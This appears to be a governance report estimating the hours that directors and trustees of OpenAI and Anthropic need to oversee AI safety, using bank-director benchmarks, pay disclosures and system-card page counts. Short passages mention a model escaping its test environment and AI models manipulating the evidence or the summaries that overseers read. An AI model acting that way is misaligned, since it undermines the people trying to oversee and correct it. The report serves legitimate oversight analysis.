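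How fast directors' hours have risen is much less certain than whether they have risen. If directors already averaged 278 hours in 2014, Sikora's starting point of less than 250 a decade ago is too low, and the rise since then may be much smaller than he suggests. Deloitte estimates an increase of 20% to 40% since 2013, but the bottom of its own range of hours rose by almost 60%.

In Spencer Stuart's surveys, the average across public and private companies fell from 278 hours in 2023 to 200 in 2024, yet 70% of the 2024 respondents said their hours had increased. The drop probably reflects a change of method rather than a lighter workload. The firm warns against comparing the two years because the 2023 average came from only 95 people. The 2023 survey also asked about each director's most complex board, which would push the answers up.

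### What declared time can and cannot show

Declared time is most useful for finding outliers. In the 2019 sample, the lowest declared time was 0.21 days per board meeting, which at eight hours a day is less than two hours to read the papers, travel and attend. Averages also show what people in the industry regard as a normal commitment, which helps candidates who have never sat on a large board decide whether they have time for it.

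These declarations are weaker evidence of how much directors work. Candidates for a bank's board have reason to declare enough days to pass, and since 2019 they have been able to look up the average. Some of the increase to 28 days may therefore come from candidates learning how many days to declare, rather than from directors working more.

The declared totals are modest evidence that applicants were not simply writing what the supervisor wanted to see. Supervisors also question high totals, so an applicant who only wanted to pass would raise the figure for the bank and keep the total down. But the average total rose by 22.5 days, and less than six of those were for the bank. This cannot establish that applicants worked the days they declared. To check that, someone would have to compare declarations with diaries or with records of when directors opened their board papers. The ECB's random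 consistency check tested the accuracy of the data, not whether directors later did the work.

Directors may overstate their hours to look diligent or to support a case for higher fees. In Korn Ferry's survey, 95% of respondents said that fees did not reflect the time and accountability the role required. Deloitte uses its estimates of directors' time to argue that many companies should review what they pay them. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance survey, directors gave higher figures for their hours than managers did. Directors may have exaggerated, or managers may not have seen the reading that directors do at home.

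Even if directors reported their working days honestly, their reports would not show how much time is enough. If every board spends too little time, a director who works the average number of days will still appear to work enough.

Directors' opinions offer some evidence on whether they have enough time, and they are fairly relaxed about it. In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 74% said they had enough time in board meetings to cover the topics that mattered, although 30% said board work took more time than they had expected. In May 2025 the Institute of Directors, a British membership body, asked its members what stops non-executives from being effective. Lack of time was not among the five most common answers from the 483 members who responded. According to the institute's *NEDs reimagined* (2026), those answers were reluctance to challenge management or major shareholders (48.7%), poor information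 from management (44.7%), too little contact with the wider organisation (40.6%), lack of curiosity (37.7%) and poor chairing (36.9%).

A shortage of hours is not among those five answers, which supports the view that more time would not fix a badly informed or overly polite board. But getting to know an organisation takes days, and a director in a hurry may well seem incurious, so a lack of time could explain some of the answers. The sample is also very different from frontier AI developers, since only 14% of respondents ran businesses with 250 or more people and 31% ran businesses with fewer than ten.

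## What AI companies disclose about their overseers' jobs, pay and hours

OpenAI and Anthropic both name their outside overseers, and Anthropic now discloses what it pays them. Neither publishes figures like the ECB's on how many days directors expect to work. The closest equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation's estimate, in its tax return, of each director's average weekly hours. Outsiders can therefore learn a fair amount about what else the overseers do, but very little about how much time they give to the AI company.

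### OpenAI's directors and their other jobs

In June 2026, OpenAI's structure page listed eight directors of the Foundation, all of whom the company describes as independent except Altman. Three more have joined since. The table lists the outside directors' main jobs, taken mostly from The Information's chart of OpenAI's leadership and Inside Philanthropy's profiles.

| Director | Main job, or last senior post |
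|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Co-founder of Sierra, an AI company; formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Formerly chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
| Zico Kolter (SSC chair) | Head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine-learning department |
| Paul Nakasone | Founder of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University; formerly director of the National Security Agency |
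| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm, when he joined |
| Nicole Seligman | Formerly general counsel of Sony |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at a US government AI centre |
| David Vélez | Founder of Nubank, a digital bank |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, a bank |

When OpenAI reorganised the SSC in September 2024, it named D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman to serve alongside Kolter. If all four are still on the committee, Christiano is the fifth member.

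Some directors may be busier than they appear in the table. Seligman had long since left Sony when she joined in March 2024, but OpenAI mentioned that she sat on the boards of three public companies. Nakasone has retired from the army but has built a second career at Vanderbilt. Kolter has another commitment besides his university job, since he co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI models.

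Christiano's other job takes up his time and also creates a conflict of interest. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI tests advanced models, including OpenAI's, so he needs to recuse himself from some matters. Staying out of CAISI's work on OpenAI would not affect the SSC, but if he stays out of SSC decisions that involve CAISI's tests, the committee has to interpret those tests without one of its two AI researchers.

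### The hours on OpenAI's tax return

American charities file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service, and anyone may read it. The charity must list everyone who served as a director during the year, paid or not, along with their pay and an estimate of the average hours per week they worked for the charity. It must enter the hours as a number, since the instructions rule out answers such as "as needed", but it does not have to support that number with timesheets.

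One hour a week is 52 hours a year, or six and a half eight-hour days. Public company directors averaged the equivalent of just under five hours a week in Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, and directors of the largest euro-area banks declare the equivalent of about eight. An entry of one or two hours a week for a member of the SSC would therefore be very low for a large company, even before considering the committee's power to hold back releases.

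A higher entry would be harder to interpret, because an average doesn't show when the work happened. Suppose a committee member works two hours a week for 50 weeks, and 50 hours a week for the two weeks when something has gone wrong. Her average is just under four hours a week. A colleague who works four hours every week, but cannot find more time during an incident, would look slightly more committed on the return. If the charity enters the same round number for every outside director, it has probably estimated a typical director's hours instead of asking each one.

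OpenAI's structure also makes the figures harder to interpret. The SSC belongs to the Foundation, so its work should appear under the Foundation's hours. Most directors also sit on the Group's board, but a charity reports hours and pay at another organisation only if the two count as related, which depends mainly on control. The Foundation controls the Group without owning most of its shares, so the public may see directors' hours and pay at both organisations or only at the Foundation, depending on how OpenAI classifies the Group. Even if the return covers both, directors who discuss the same topic in back-to-back meetings of the two boards can only guess how to divide the time.

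The returns also come out too late to help anyone judge a current problem. A charity that reports by calendar year must file by mid-May of the following year but can extend the deadline by six months. The return for 2025 covers only about two months of the present structure. The return for 2026, the first to cover the attack on Hugging Face, may not be available until November 2027.

A securities filing would reveal more about pay, but not about hours. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. If it does, it will have to disclose in its prospectus what the Group paid each outside director in the previous financial year.

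### Part-time volunteers without staff?

The SSC has been dismissed as a group of part-time volunteers without staff. The part-time claim is easy to confirm, since Kolter runs a university department, Christiano works for the government, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone serves on the committee full-time.

The Foundation's tax return can show whether its directors were volunteers in any year it covers, because the charity has to report a director's pay even when it is zero. An unpaid director would still be just as bound by her legal duties, but she would find it harder to give up other work. That matters more for a professor than for someone who has already made a fortune in software.

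The most important question about the committee's resources is whether it has staff, which is also the hardest to check. OpenAI's agreement with California entitles the Foundation to staff from the Group, so a claim that the SSC has none would need evidence. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many people work for the committee, if any, or whether they answer to Kolter or to the managers whose decisions he reviews. An analyst whom the committee hires and can dismiss differs from an employee whom the Group lends it for a week before each release.

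This dispute is largely about practice, so the legal documents can't resolve it. In the month after the reorganisation, Not For Private Gain argued that how OpenAI implemented its new structure could matter more than the legal outcome, and proposed five indicators to watch over the following year. By September 2026, the coalition believed the structure had faced its "most significant test yet". The public still doesn't know how many people the SSC had available during that test. OpenAI could refute the claim about staff by publishing a headcount and an organisation chart, which would do little harm to its security or business.

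### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has disclosed much more about pay because it had to in order to sell shares. It filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) dates the second amendment to 10 November. Nine days later the company began trading on the Nasdaq, having raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Coverage of the amendment has focused on the share price and the company's finances. The latest public account of what the overseers earn is Financial Express's (2026) report of the terms in the October version.

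| Role | Cash per year | Stock per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | $400,000 | None | $400,000 |
| Chair of the trust | $425,000 | None | $425,000 |
| Outside director | $100,000 | $325,000 | $425,000 |
| Outside director who chairs a committee | $130,000 | $325,000 | $455,000 |

Anthropic had no formal pay policy for outside directors in 2025. It adopted one in September 2026 and set it to take effect the day before its registration statement did. The annual stock awards begin with the 2027 annual meeting, so no director has yet received a full year's pay under the policy.

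An ordinary director earns the same in total as the trust's chair, but about three-quarters of the director's pay is in Anthropic stock. The trustees' pay may not depend on the company's profits or actions. Whether sums of this size could make either group reluctant to displease the company is a separate question from whether they have enough time.

Trustees' pay does not show how much they work, because the prospectus describes a flat annual fee, not an hourly or daily rate. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, Quartz (2026) reported that trustees' compensation was limited to time and service. The annual fee works out to $20,000 a day for a trustee who works 20 days a year and $4,000 a day for one who works 100. Either workload would be consistent with what Anthropic has published. The fee is high enough that the company could reasonably expect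 a large commitment, but it has not said publicly how large.

### The trustees

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. He will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a shareholder that cannot vote its shares.

Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, when he became a trustee. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. CNA reported on 21 October that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science, had joined them. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (The Irish Times, 2026) mentions five trustees, who would be Stubbs and the other four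 if none of those four has left since July. Recent coverage confirms that Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke remain trustees but does not confirm that Cuéllar does.

None of the five works mainly in AI safety. After reading the prospectus, thezvi similarly concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be the right mix for choosing directors, since trustees don't need to be able to judge an evaluation for deception to tell whether someone would make a good director.

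When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic said the trust selects directors and also advises the board and leadership on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. Choosing a director might take a few weeks of effort every year or two. Advising on risk could take almost any amount of time, depending on how often the company asks for advice and how closely the trustees look. Anthropic has not disclosed how often it consults them.

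### What the other $7 million paid for

Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. At present rates, fees for five trustees, including the chair's extra $25,000, would total $2.025 million a year, or only about $1.5 million for nine months.

The actual fees were probably lower still. Bernanke became the fourth trustee only in July, and Stubbs joined after the nine months had ended. If the trust had three trustees until July and four after that, their fees at the present rates would have come to roughly $1 million. This leaves between $6.9 million and $7.4 million unexplained. If Anthropic paid the trustees separately, their fees explain none of the $8.4 million.

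Legal advice is a plausible one. In the months before the listing, Anthropic strengthened its founders' voting power and gave them a say in one of the trust's four board appointments. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told The Irish Times that these changes "watered down" the trust's authority, although he did not think they fundamentally altered how Anthropic is governed. The trust would have needed its own lawyers while its powers were being negotiated, and lawyers for a transaction of this size are expensive.

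The money could instead have gone on staff and technical advisers. At $500,000 a year each, $6.9 million would pay for 18 people for nine months. With even half that many, the trust could read far more than five part-time trustees could alone, which would greatly change any judgement about whether they have enough time. Or the trust may not have spent the money. A payment made in 2026 could be a reserve for later years, which would help the trust keep working if it had a dispute with the company.

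Next year's payments would help to distinguish these explanations, because legal costs should fall sharply now that Anthropic has listed, whereas salaries would continue. The timing makes legal work seem the most likely use of at least part of the money, but this is a guess.

The company can afford to pay for staff. It had revenue of $33.2 billion over the same nine months, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so the trust cost it about 0.025% of revenue.

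### A safety committee with two members

Narasimhan has run Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies, since 2018. He joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, serves with Liddell on its safety and risk committee, and chairs its compensation committee, which oversees executives' pay.

In his first year he is therefore learning about a new industry, serving on two committees and chairing one, while running another company. Bank supervisors would look at each of these.

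His availability matters more because the committee is small. A five-member committee would still have four people available if one were travelling or dealing with a crisis elsewhere. If a serious incident at Anthropic came in the same week as a failed drug trial at Novartis, Liddell might have to handle the committee's work alone. The rest of the board could step in, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who is its lead independent director, according to KSL. But directors who had not followed the committee's work would first need time to catch up.

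Anthropic considers Narasimhan's experience of leading a large company in a highly regulated industry relevant to its board, and most people with that experience also have demanding jobs. A retired drug executive would have more time but less recent knowledge of regulators. Investors could assess this trade-off better if Anthropic disclosed how many days it expects him to spend on the role.

### Applying the bank count

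The EU's directorship limit (one executive and two non-executive seats, or four non-executive seats) does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, and no supervisor has assessed their directors under it. The following is only an analysis of how their seats might be counted.

| Person | Posts considered | Likely count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis; Anthropic director | One executive, one non-executive | One seat to spare |
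| Reed Hastings, posts in May 2025 | Chair of Netflix; director of Anthropic and possibly Bloomberg; board member of a charter school network | Three non-executive, or one executive and two non-executive | One seat to spare, or at the limit |
| Nicole Seligman, posts in March 2024 | OpenAI director; director of three public companies | Four non-executive | At the limit |
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI Foundation director; observer at the Group; head of a university department | None, or one non-executive | At least three seats to spare |

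All four would probably pass. Hastings's result depends on whether a supervisor would treat his position at Netflix as executive. *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (Advanced Television, 2025) lists his posts and also mentions Facebook and Microsoft, whose boards he had left years earlier. The school network would not count because it is non-profit. Seligman came closest to the limit. One more commercial seat would have taken her over it, though her other seats may have changed since 2024.

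OpenAI's structure means its directors would have especially few directorships counted. A supervisor might not count a Foundation seat if it accepted that the Foundation is mainly a charity. Otherwise, privileged counting would probably treat the Foundation and the Group as one, so seats on both boards would count as one directorship. Taylor chairs the OpenAI board and co-founded another company, but he would be counted as holding only one executive and one non-executive directorship.

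OpenAI could add zero to the count for Kolter and Christiano, who are only observers at the Group. Kolter would then appear to hold no directorship there, although he chairs the committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The count would be just as uninformative about Shah. He runs a large organisation but might also have a count of zero, because his main employer is a non-profit and the trust is neither a company's board nor a commercial body.

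The bank supervisors' second check, which covers time, would be much harder for some of these people to pass. Anthropic would have to be compared with the largest banks because of its revenue and the $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases that Observer reports. Directors of those banks declare 52.7 days a year for the role. Adding that to a chief executive's full working year of about 225 days would bring Narasimhan's total to about 278 days.

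That would not rule him out, since some bank directors with full-time jobs also declare commitments that add up to more than a working year. But a supervisor would want to know which other work he could set aside during an emergency at Anthropic, and might ask the company to appoint a third member to the safety and risk committee. Kolter and Shah would face similar questions, since running a department or a global charity takes the same number of days whether or not it counts as a directorship.

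### What the public will and won't learn next

Neither company has published how often its safety committee meets, who attends, or how much time it asked its overseers to commit. American securities rules require Anthropic to disclose the board seats its directors have held at other public companies over the past five years, but not their seats at charities or most private companies, which the ECB would also want to see. OpenAI, as a private company, doesn't have to disclose even its directors' seats at public companies.

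Anthropic will soon fill some of these gaps. Before its 2027 annual meeting, it must send shareholders a proxy statement, the document that explains what they are voting on. The statement must give the number of board meetings in the previous year and name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings of the board and the committees they served on. These will be the first attendance figures for the board of a frontier AI developer that has its own oversight trust. Anthropic will have been a listed company for only a few weeks of the period they cover.

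The same rules require Anthropic to report how many meetings its audit, nominating and compensation committees held, but they don't cover the trustees' meetings because the trust is not its board. Shareholders will therefore learn how often Narasimhan met colleagues to discuss executives' pay. Anthropic would not have to disclose how often he and Liddell met to discuss the safety of its models.

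## How much work following a frontier AI company would take

The hours needed to oversee a frontier AI company are easier to estimate for Anthropic than for OpenAI because Anthropic publishes a long system card with each model. On moderate assumptions, an Anthropic director who reads the safety-related parts of these cards and does the ordinary work of a board member needs about 300 hours a year. Most of the inputs to this estimate are assumptions, which readers can replace with their own. For comparison, directors of euro-area banks declare an average time commitment of 224 hours a year (28 eight-hour days), and those at the largest banks declare about 420 hours (52.7 days).

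### A year of releases

Anthropic published at least 12 system cards between February and October 2026, or about one every three weeks. The count covers only those months, so the full-year total may be higher.

Haiku is the smallest of the models, followed by Sonnet and then Opus. Mythos 5 is a more powerful model that only selected partners can use, and Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards, for general use.

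The page counts for four system cards come from outside readers: *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026); *Overview*, a wiki about Mythos Preview; allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*; and Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Five counts come from Anthropic's page numbers, including those in its *System Card* for Opus 4.8. The counts for the three latest models, which Anthropic (2026) lists on its Transparency Hub, are guesses based on the length of similar cards.

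| Model | Date of card, 2026 | Pages | Source of the page count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 212 | *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February | At least 133 | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 244 | *Overview* |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 232 | allthings.how |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 246 | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 319 | Bike4Mind |
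| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 145 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 194 | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 212 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 200 | Assumed |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | 140 | Assumed |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | 120 | Assumed |
| **Total** | | **About 2,400** | |

The amount of reading varies from month to month. Between 28 May and 30 June, Anthropic published three cards totalling 710 pages. A director reading 30 pages an hour would have needed about 24 hours over those five weeks to read them all.

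Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the risks of its models together and explain why the company thinks it should go ahead. It issued these in February and August 2026. On 10 February it released a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The estimate assumes 100 pages for each Risk Report and 50 for the sabotage report, or 250 in all.

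### From pages to hours

In the three cards whose text is easiest to measure, a page has between 1,700 and 1,850 characters, or roughly 300 words. Someone reading carefully at 150 words a minute would read 30 pages an hour. The low case assumes 40 pages an hour. The high case assumes 20, which leaves time to study the charts and look things up.

A director can read selectively. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the executive summary, the tests for catastrophic risks and the cybersecurity chapter take up 56 of the 319 pages, or just under 20%. Adding the chapters on safeguards, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) brings the total to 204 pages, or about 65%. Most of the rest is benchmark scores, material on the model's own welfare, and appendices. In the low case, a director reads the smaller share,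 in the middle case the larger share, and in the high case the whole card.

The full calculation is:

Hours a year = (2,400 × share read + 250) ÷ pages an hour + 12 × hours of questions per release + other safety papers + meetings + preparation for ordinary business + learning

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each system card read | 20% | 65% | 100% |
| Pages an hour | 40 | 30 | 20 |
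| Hours reading system cards and risk reports | 18 | 60 | 133 |
| Hours on other safety papers | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Hours on questions to staff (1, 3 or 6 per release) | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| Hours in board and committee meetings | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Hours preparing for ordinary board business | 35 | 70 | 120 |
| Hours of learning | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| **Total hours** | **127** | **301** | **565** |
| Compared with 224 hours | 97 to spare | 77 short | 341 short |
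| Compared with 420 hours | 293 to spare | 119 to spare | 145 short |

The low and middle cases assume seven board meetings a year, and the high case assumes ten. Ordinary business means everything a board does apart from safety, such as accounts, strategy, executives' pay and, since November, the duties of a listed company. Other safety papers include the internal comments on each Risk Report, updates on breaches of policy, and changes to the policy, which the board must approve. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July.

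None of the cases includes an emergency, so a director would have to handle one in whatever time is left over. In the middle case, a director who gives as much time as directors at the largest banks would have about 15 days left, while a director who gives as much time as the average bank director would have none.

### What would change the total

The total depends most on how closely the director reads. With the other assumptions at their middle values, going from the low to the high estimate for reading raises the total from 259 hours to 374. Preparation for ordinary board business has the next largest effect, with a difference of 85 hours between its low and high estimates.

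Cutting the reading is not enough to bring the middle case within 224 hours, because meetings and ordinary business take 140, which leaves 84 for all the safety work, including learning. Fewer releases would help only modestly, since each one takes a director about seven hours in the middle case. If Anthropic halved the number of releases, she would still need about 257 hours.

The estimate may be too high because much of each card repeats the previous one. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reviewed that model's card six weeks after Opus 4.7's and concentrated on what had changed, although he still found plenty to discuss. Managers can also give directors a short paper instead of the full card. But the estimate may be too low because system cards are public, so they leave out confidential material that a director might need, and they cover little of what happens between releases.

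A director who reads only summaries also depends on their being accurate. The executive summary of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally rated alignment risk as "low", while the body rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after publishing the card. The mistake made the risk look slightly higher than Anthropic thought it was, so it probably did no harm. But the difference between the ratings mattered to Anthropic, which raised its own estimate from very low to low in August.

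The hours also depend on the overseer's role. Trustees do not handle ordinary board business, so they would need about 161 hours in the middle case, plus time for the trust's own meetings and for choosing directors. Members of OpenAI's SSC would need more time for safety because they can hold back a model. If OpenAI produced as much safety material as Anthropic, an SSC member who read and questioned it at the high case's level, but otherwise matched the middle case, would need about 410 hours. That is nearly the whole time budget of a director at one of the largest banks.

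### Waiting for the next meeting

A director can have enough time over the year and still hear about a problem too late. The ECB's averages of 28 days a year and 3.9 days per board meeting suggest about 7.2 meetings a year, or one every 51 days. A problem that arises at a random time would come, on average, about 25 days before the next meeting. At the rate Anthropic published system cards in 2026, it would probably release another model in that time.

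This estimate is approximate, because dividing one average by another doesn't give the true average number of meetings. If one director declares 40 days a year for 20 meetings and another declares 16 days for four, they average 28 days a year and three days per meeting. That suggests about nine meetings a year, but their boards average 12. The ECB's figures also come from banks of all sizes, and an AI company's board may meet more often. With 12 evenly spaced meetings a year, the average wait for the next one would be about 15 days.

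Uneven schedules increase the average wait for the next board meeting, because a random event is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. With seven evenly spaced meetings a year, the average wait is 26 days. If one gap lasted 95 days over the summer and the other six lasted 45 days each, the average would rise to 29 days, and the board would not meet until more than three months after an event at the start of the summer gap.

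These delays could become more serious if AI research speeds up. When Christiano joined the SSC, he wrote that algorithms could improve more in the six months after AI fully automates AI research than they had in almost a decade. He was very uncertain about when this would happen, with estimates ranging from several months to several years away. A board that met as often as the bank directors did would hold only three or four scheduled meetings in those six months.

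The simplest way for a board to meet before its next scheduled meeting is an emergency call, which could bring directors together within a day. But someone first has to recognise the emergency and decide to call the directors, and enough of them have to be free.

Suppose managers recognise 80% of serious events and arrange a call within a day, while the other 20% wait the full 25 days. The average delay falls to 5.8 days, and unrecognised events account for five of those days. Arranging the call within an hour would cut the average only to about five days, whereas raising recognition from 80% to 90% would cut it to 3.4 days.

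A board can also delegate authority in advance. It might allow the chair of its safety committee to stop a release for three days while the other members read the evidence. The chair could then act without waiting for a quorum, but the board would rely heavily on one person who may have another full-time job. A deputy with the same authority would reduce that reliance.

Preset triggers are faster still. The board could decide, for example, that if a model gets out of its test environment, staff must stop the test and may not restart it without the committee's approval. If directors were then slow to decide, they would delay the company's work but would not let the problem continue. However, false alarms would hold up work needlessly, and managers might be tempted to read the trigger narrowly. The board also cannot write triggers for events it has not foreseen.

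### What must reach the overseers, and when

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each release. After approving the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must share it, their decision and the internal comments with the board and the trust.

Directors and trustees therefore usually receive a decision that managers have already made. However, both bodies must approve a report that relies on the argument about competitors' risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the research organisation GovAI, describes this rule as covering decisions "partly based" on such an argument. The July version is narrower and requires approval only if the argument plays "a major role". If the argument plays a part and Anthropic thinks industry-wide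 risk is high, the report must include extra analysis.

The policy contains several other duties to report upwards:

- The company must regularly brief the trust on training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analysis.
- The board must receive quarterly updates on reports that someone may have broken the policy. If the company substantiates such a report and it involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.
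- When a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct, at least one of the people who receive it must be a director.
- The company must share its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for reducing risk, with both the board and the trust.

Since April, trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto the company's choice of reviewers. The timing limits the review's usefulness. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and trust do and have 30 days to comment, so their comments could arrive five weeks after the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish these reviews before the board and trust consider the report.

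At OpenAI, the SSC's approval right gives it more power over each decision. But its chair still receives his regular papers on the board's timetable, so he has to learn about anything urgent in other ways.

The following table sets Anthropic's reporting duties against the stages of a model's life.

| Stage | What an overseer's view could still change | What the policy sends upwards |
|---|---|---|
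| Planning | Whether to train the model, and which safeguards and tests must be ready first | The roadmap, to the board and trust; briefings to the trust |
| Training | How closely staff monitor the model, what it can reach, and whether to pause | Briefings to the trust |
| Internal use | Which staff may use the model, for what, and with what access | A later review in the Risk Report, for the riskiest internal models |
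| Evaluation | Which tests staff run, who checks them, and whether weak evidence delays the model | Briefings to the trust |
| Release | The date, the safeguards and who gets access | Risk Reports every three to six months, with no separate report for each release |
| Monitoring | Tighter safeguards, narrower access or withdrawal | Quarterly updates on possible breaches, and prompt notice of serious ones |

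Overseers have the most influence during planning, when changes are easy to make and nobody has promised customers a date. An extra test requested at that stage might take staff a few days, but the same request in the week of a launch could delay the whole release. Oversight also matters while a model is in internal use. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, by which time staff may have used the model for weeks.

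A company can still choose how to release a model as well as whether to release it. Anthropic released one underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and to a small group of partners as Mythos 5. A director worried about cyberattacks could have argued about which partners should get Mythos 5, or how strong Fable 5's safeguards should be.

Once a model is released, overseers can only limit further harm. Safeguards may also change quickly. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed how the model responded to requests for help with building competing AI systems, and rewrote the system card to match. A board paper written at launch would have been out of date on that point within two days.

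### Deciding only the large questions

A good objection to this estimate is that boards hire managers so that directors don't have to follow everything, and most of these releases raised no new question about catastrophic risk. For example, Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5.5 didn't reach its higher risk thresholds partly because Opus 5.5, which was more capable on most tests, didn't reach them either. A director could reasonably concentrate on the few models that advance what AI can do and the few judgements that were close.

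The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how well this can work. In the summary, Anthropic warns that it was much less sure than with earlier models that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons. The tests behind that judgement and Anthropic's conclusions take up only nine of the card's 319 pages. A director could read those pages in half an hour and spend the rest of the evening questioning the people who wrote them.

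This saves time only if someone reliable picks the nine pages. At Anthropic, the managers whom the board oversees largely make the first selection. They judge whether an internal model is much riskier than its predecessors, whether a breach of the policy is material and, presumably, whether the argument about competitors plays a major role. They can be honest and still judge wrongly, and a director who sees only the questions they select would have trouble noticing.

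A director who chose which models to follow by capability could also miss risks. Skipping the Sonnet and Haiku cards would save about 24 hours in the middle case, but Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of Haiku 5.5 that a less capable model can still pose alignment risk. A major concern may also first appear as a detail in a test log. Anthropic raised its overall estimate of alignment risk in August because of incidents during cybersecurity testing, which a director focused on launches might not have asked about.

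The policy provides some checks on the managers' choices. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report possible breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At the trust's regular briefings, trustees can raise questions that managers have not selected. These checks make it less likely that something important goes unnoticed, but employees and trustees still have to know enough to recognise it.

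A director might also ask an AI model to pick out what matters in the documents. That would save many hours, but she would then depend on the model's selection, which is especially concerning if the model came from the company she oversees. Anthropic's policy warns that, once AI can automate research, models may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. The same concern would apply to a model that decides what a director reads.

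Directors can check what managers choose to report by reading a sample of the system cards themselves. A director who read two randomly chosen cards in full each year, at 20 pages an hour, would need about 20 hours. She could then compare them with what managers had told the board. If managers had left out something that would have changed her mind, she would have good reason to doubt their summaries of the cards she hadn't read.

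## What statistical studies find about directors with many seats

When a director's work elsewhere suddenly grows, the companies she oversees tend to do slightly worse. This is the best-supported finding from more than twenty years of research on busy directors, whom most studies define as people with three or more board seats. The finding doesn't show that companies should avoid such people, because the directors with the most seats may also be the most able. Researchers have also mostly measured profits and share prices, which are poor guides to whether a board would prevent a rare disaster.

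### Overstretched or in demand

Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, tested what they called the Busyness Hypothesis, that people who sit on many boards become overcommitted and neglect their duties. Such a director might avoid time-consuming committees, skim board papers, or accept management's account without checking it.

The rival view is that holding many seats is a good sign, because companies invite directors who have done well elsewhere, and each board gives a director experience and contacts she can use on the others.

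Both views can be true, in which case a simple comparison will mislead. Suppose each extra seat lowers a company's value by 1% because its director has less time, but directors who attract extra seats are good enough to raise the company's value by 1%. Companies with busy directors would be worth the same as other companies, and a researcher comparing them would conclude that extra seats do no harm, even though each company would gain if its director gave up a seat elsewhere.

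Ferris and colleagues found signs of this selection. Directors whose companies had been more profitable held more seats and were more likely to gain another. Selection can also make busy directors look worse, for example if struggling companies recruit well-known people to help rescue them. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006) found no sign that companies with poor results appointed busier directors. But busy directors were more likely to leave after a company's shares had done badly, which would make the boards they remained on look better.

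### Comparing busy boards with others

The best-known studies have different results. Ferris and colleagues studied established American companies, as did Fich and Shivdasani, while *Are busy boards detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2013) focused on newly listed ones. All three studies count a director as busy if she holds three or more seats, but they use different measures of how busy a whole board is.

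In the table, the market-to-book ratio compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets in its accounts. Return on assets is profit as a share of those assets.

| Study | Companies | Main measure of a board's busyness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferris and colleagues | 3,190 with assets of at least $100 million in 1995 | Average number of seats per director | No significant link with market-to-book ratio two years later |
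| Fich and Shivdasani | 508 large industrial companies, 1989–95 | Whether at least half the outside directors are busy | Busy boards: market-to-book ratio 0.04 lower, return on assets 0.24 percentage points lower |
| Field and colleagues | Companies that listed in 1996–2008 | Whether at least half the directors are busy | Busy boards: higher company value |

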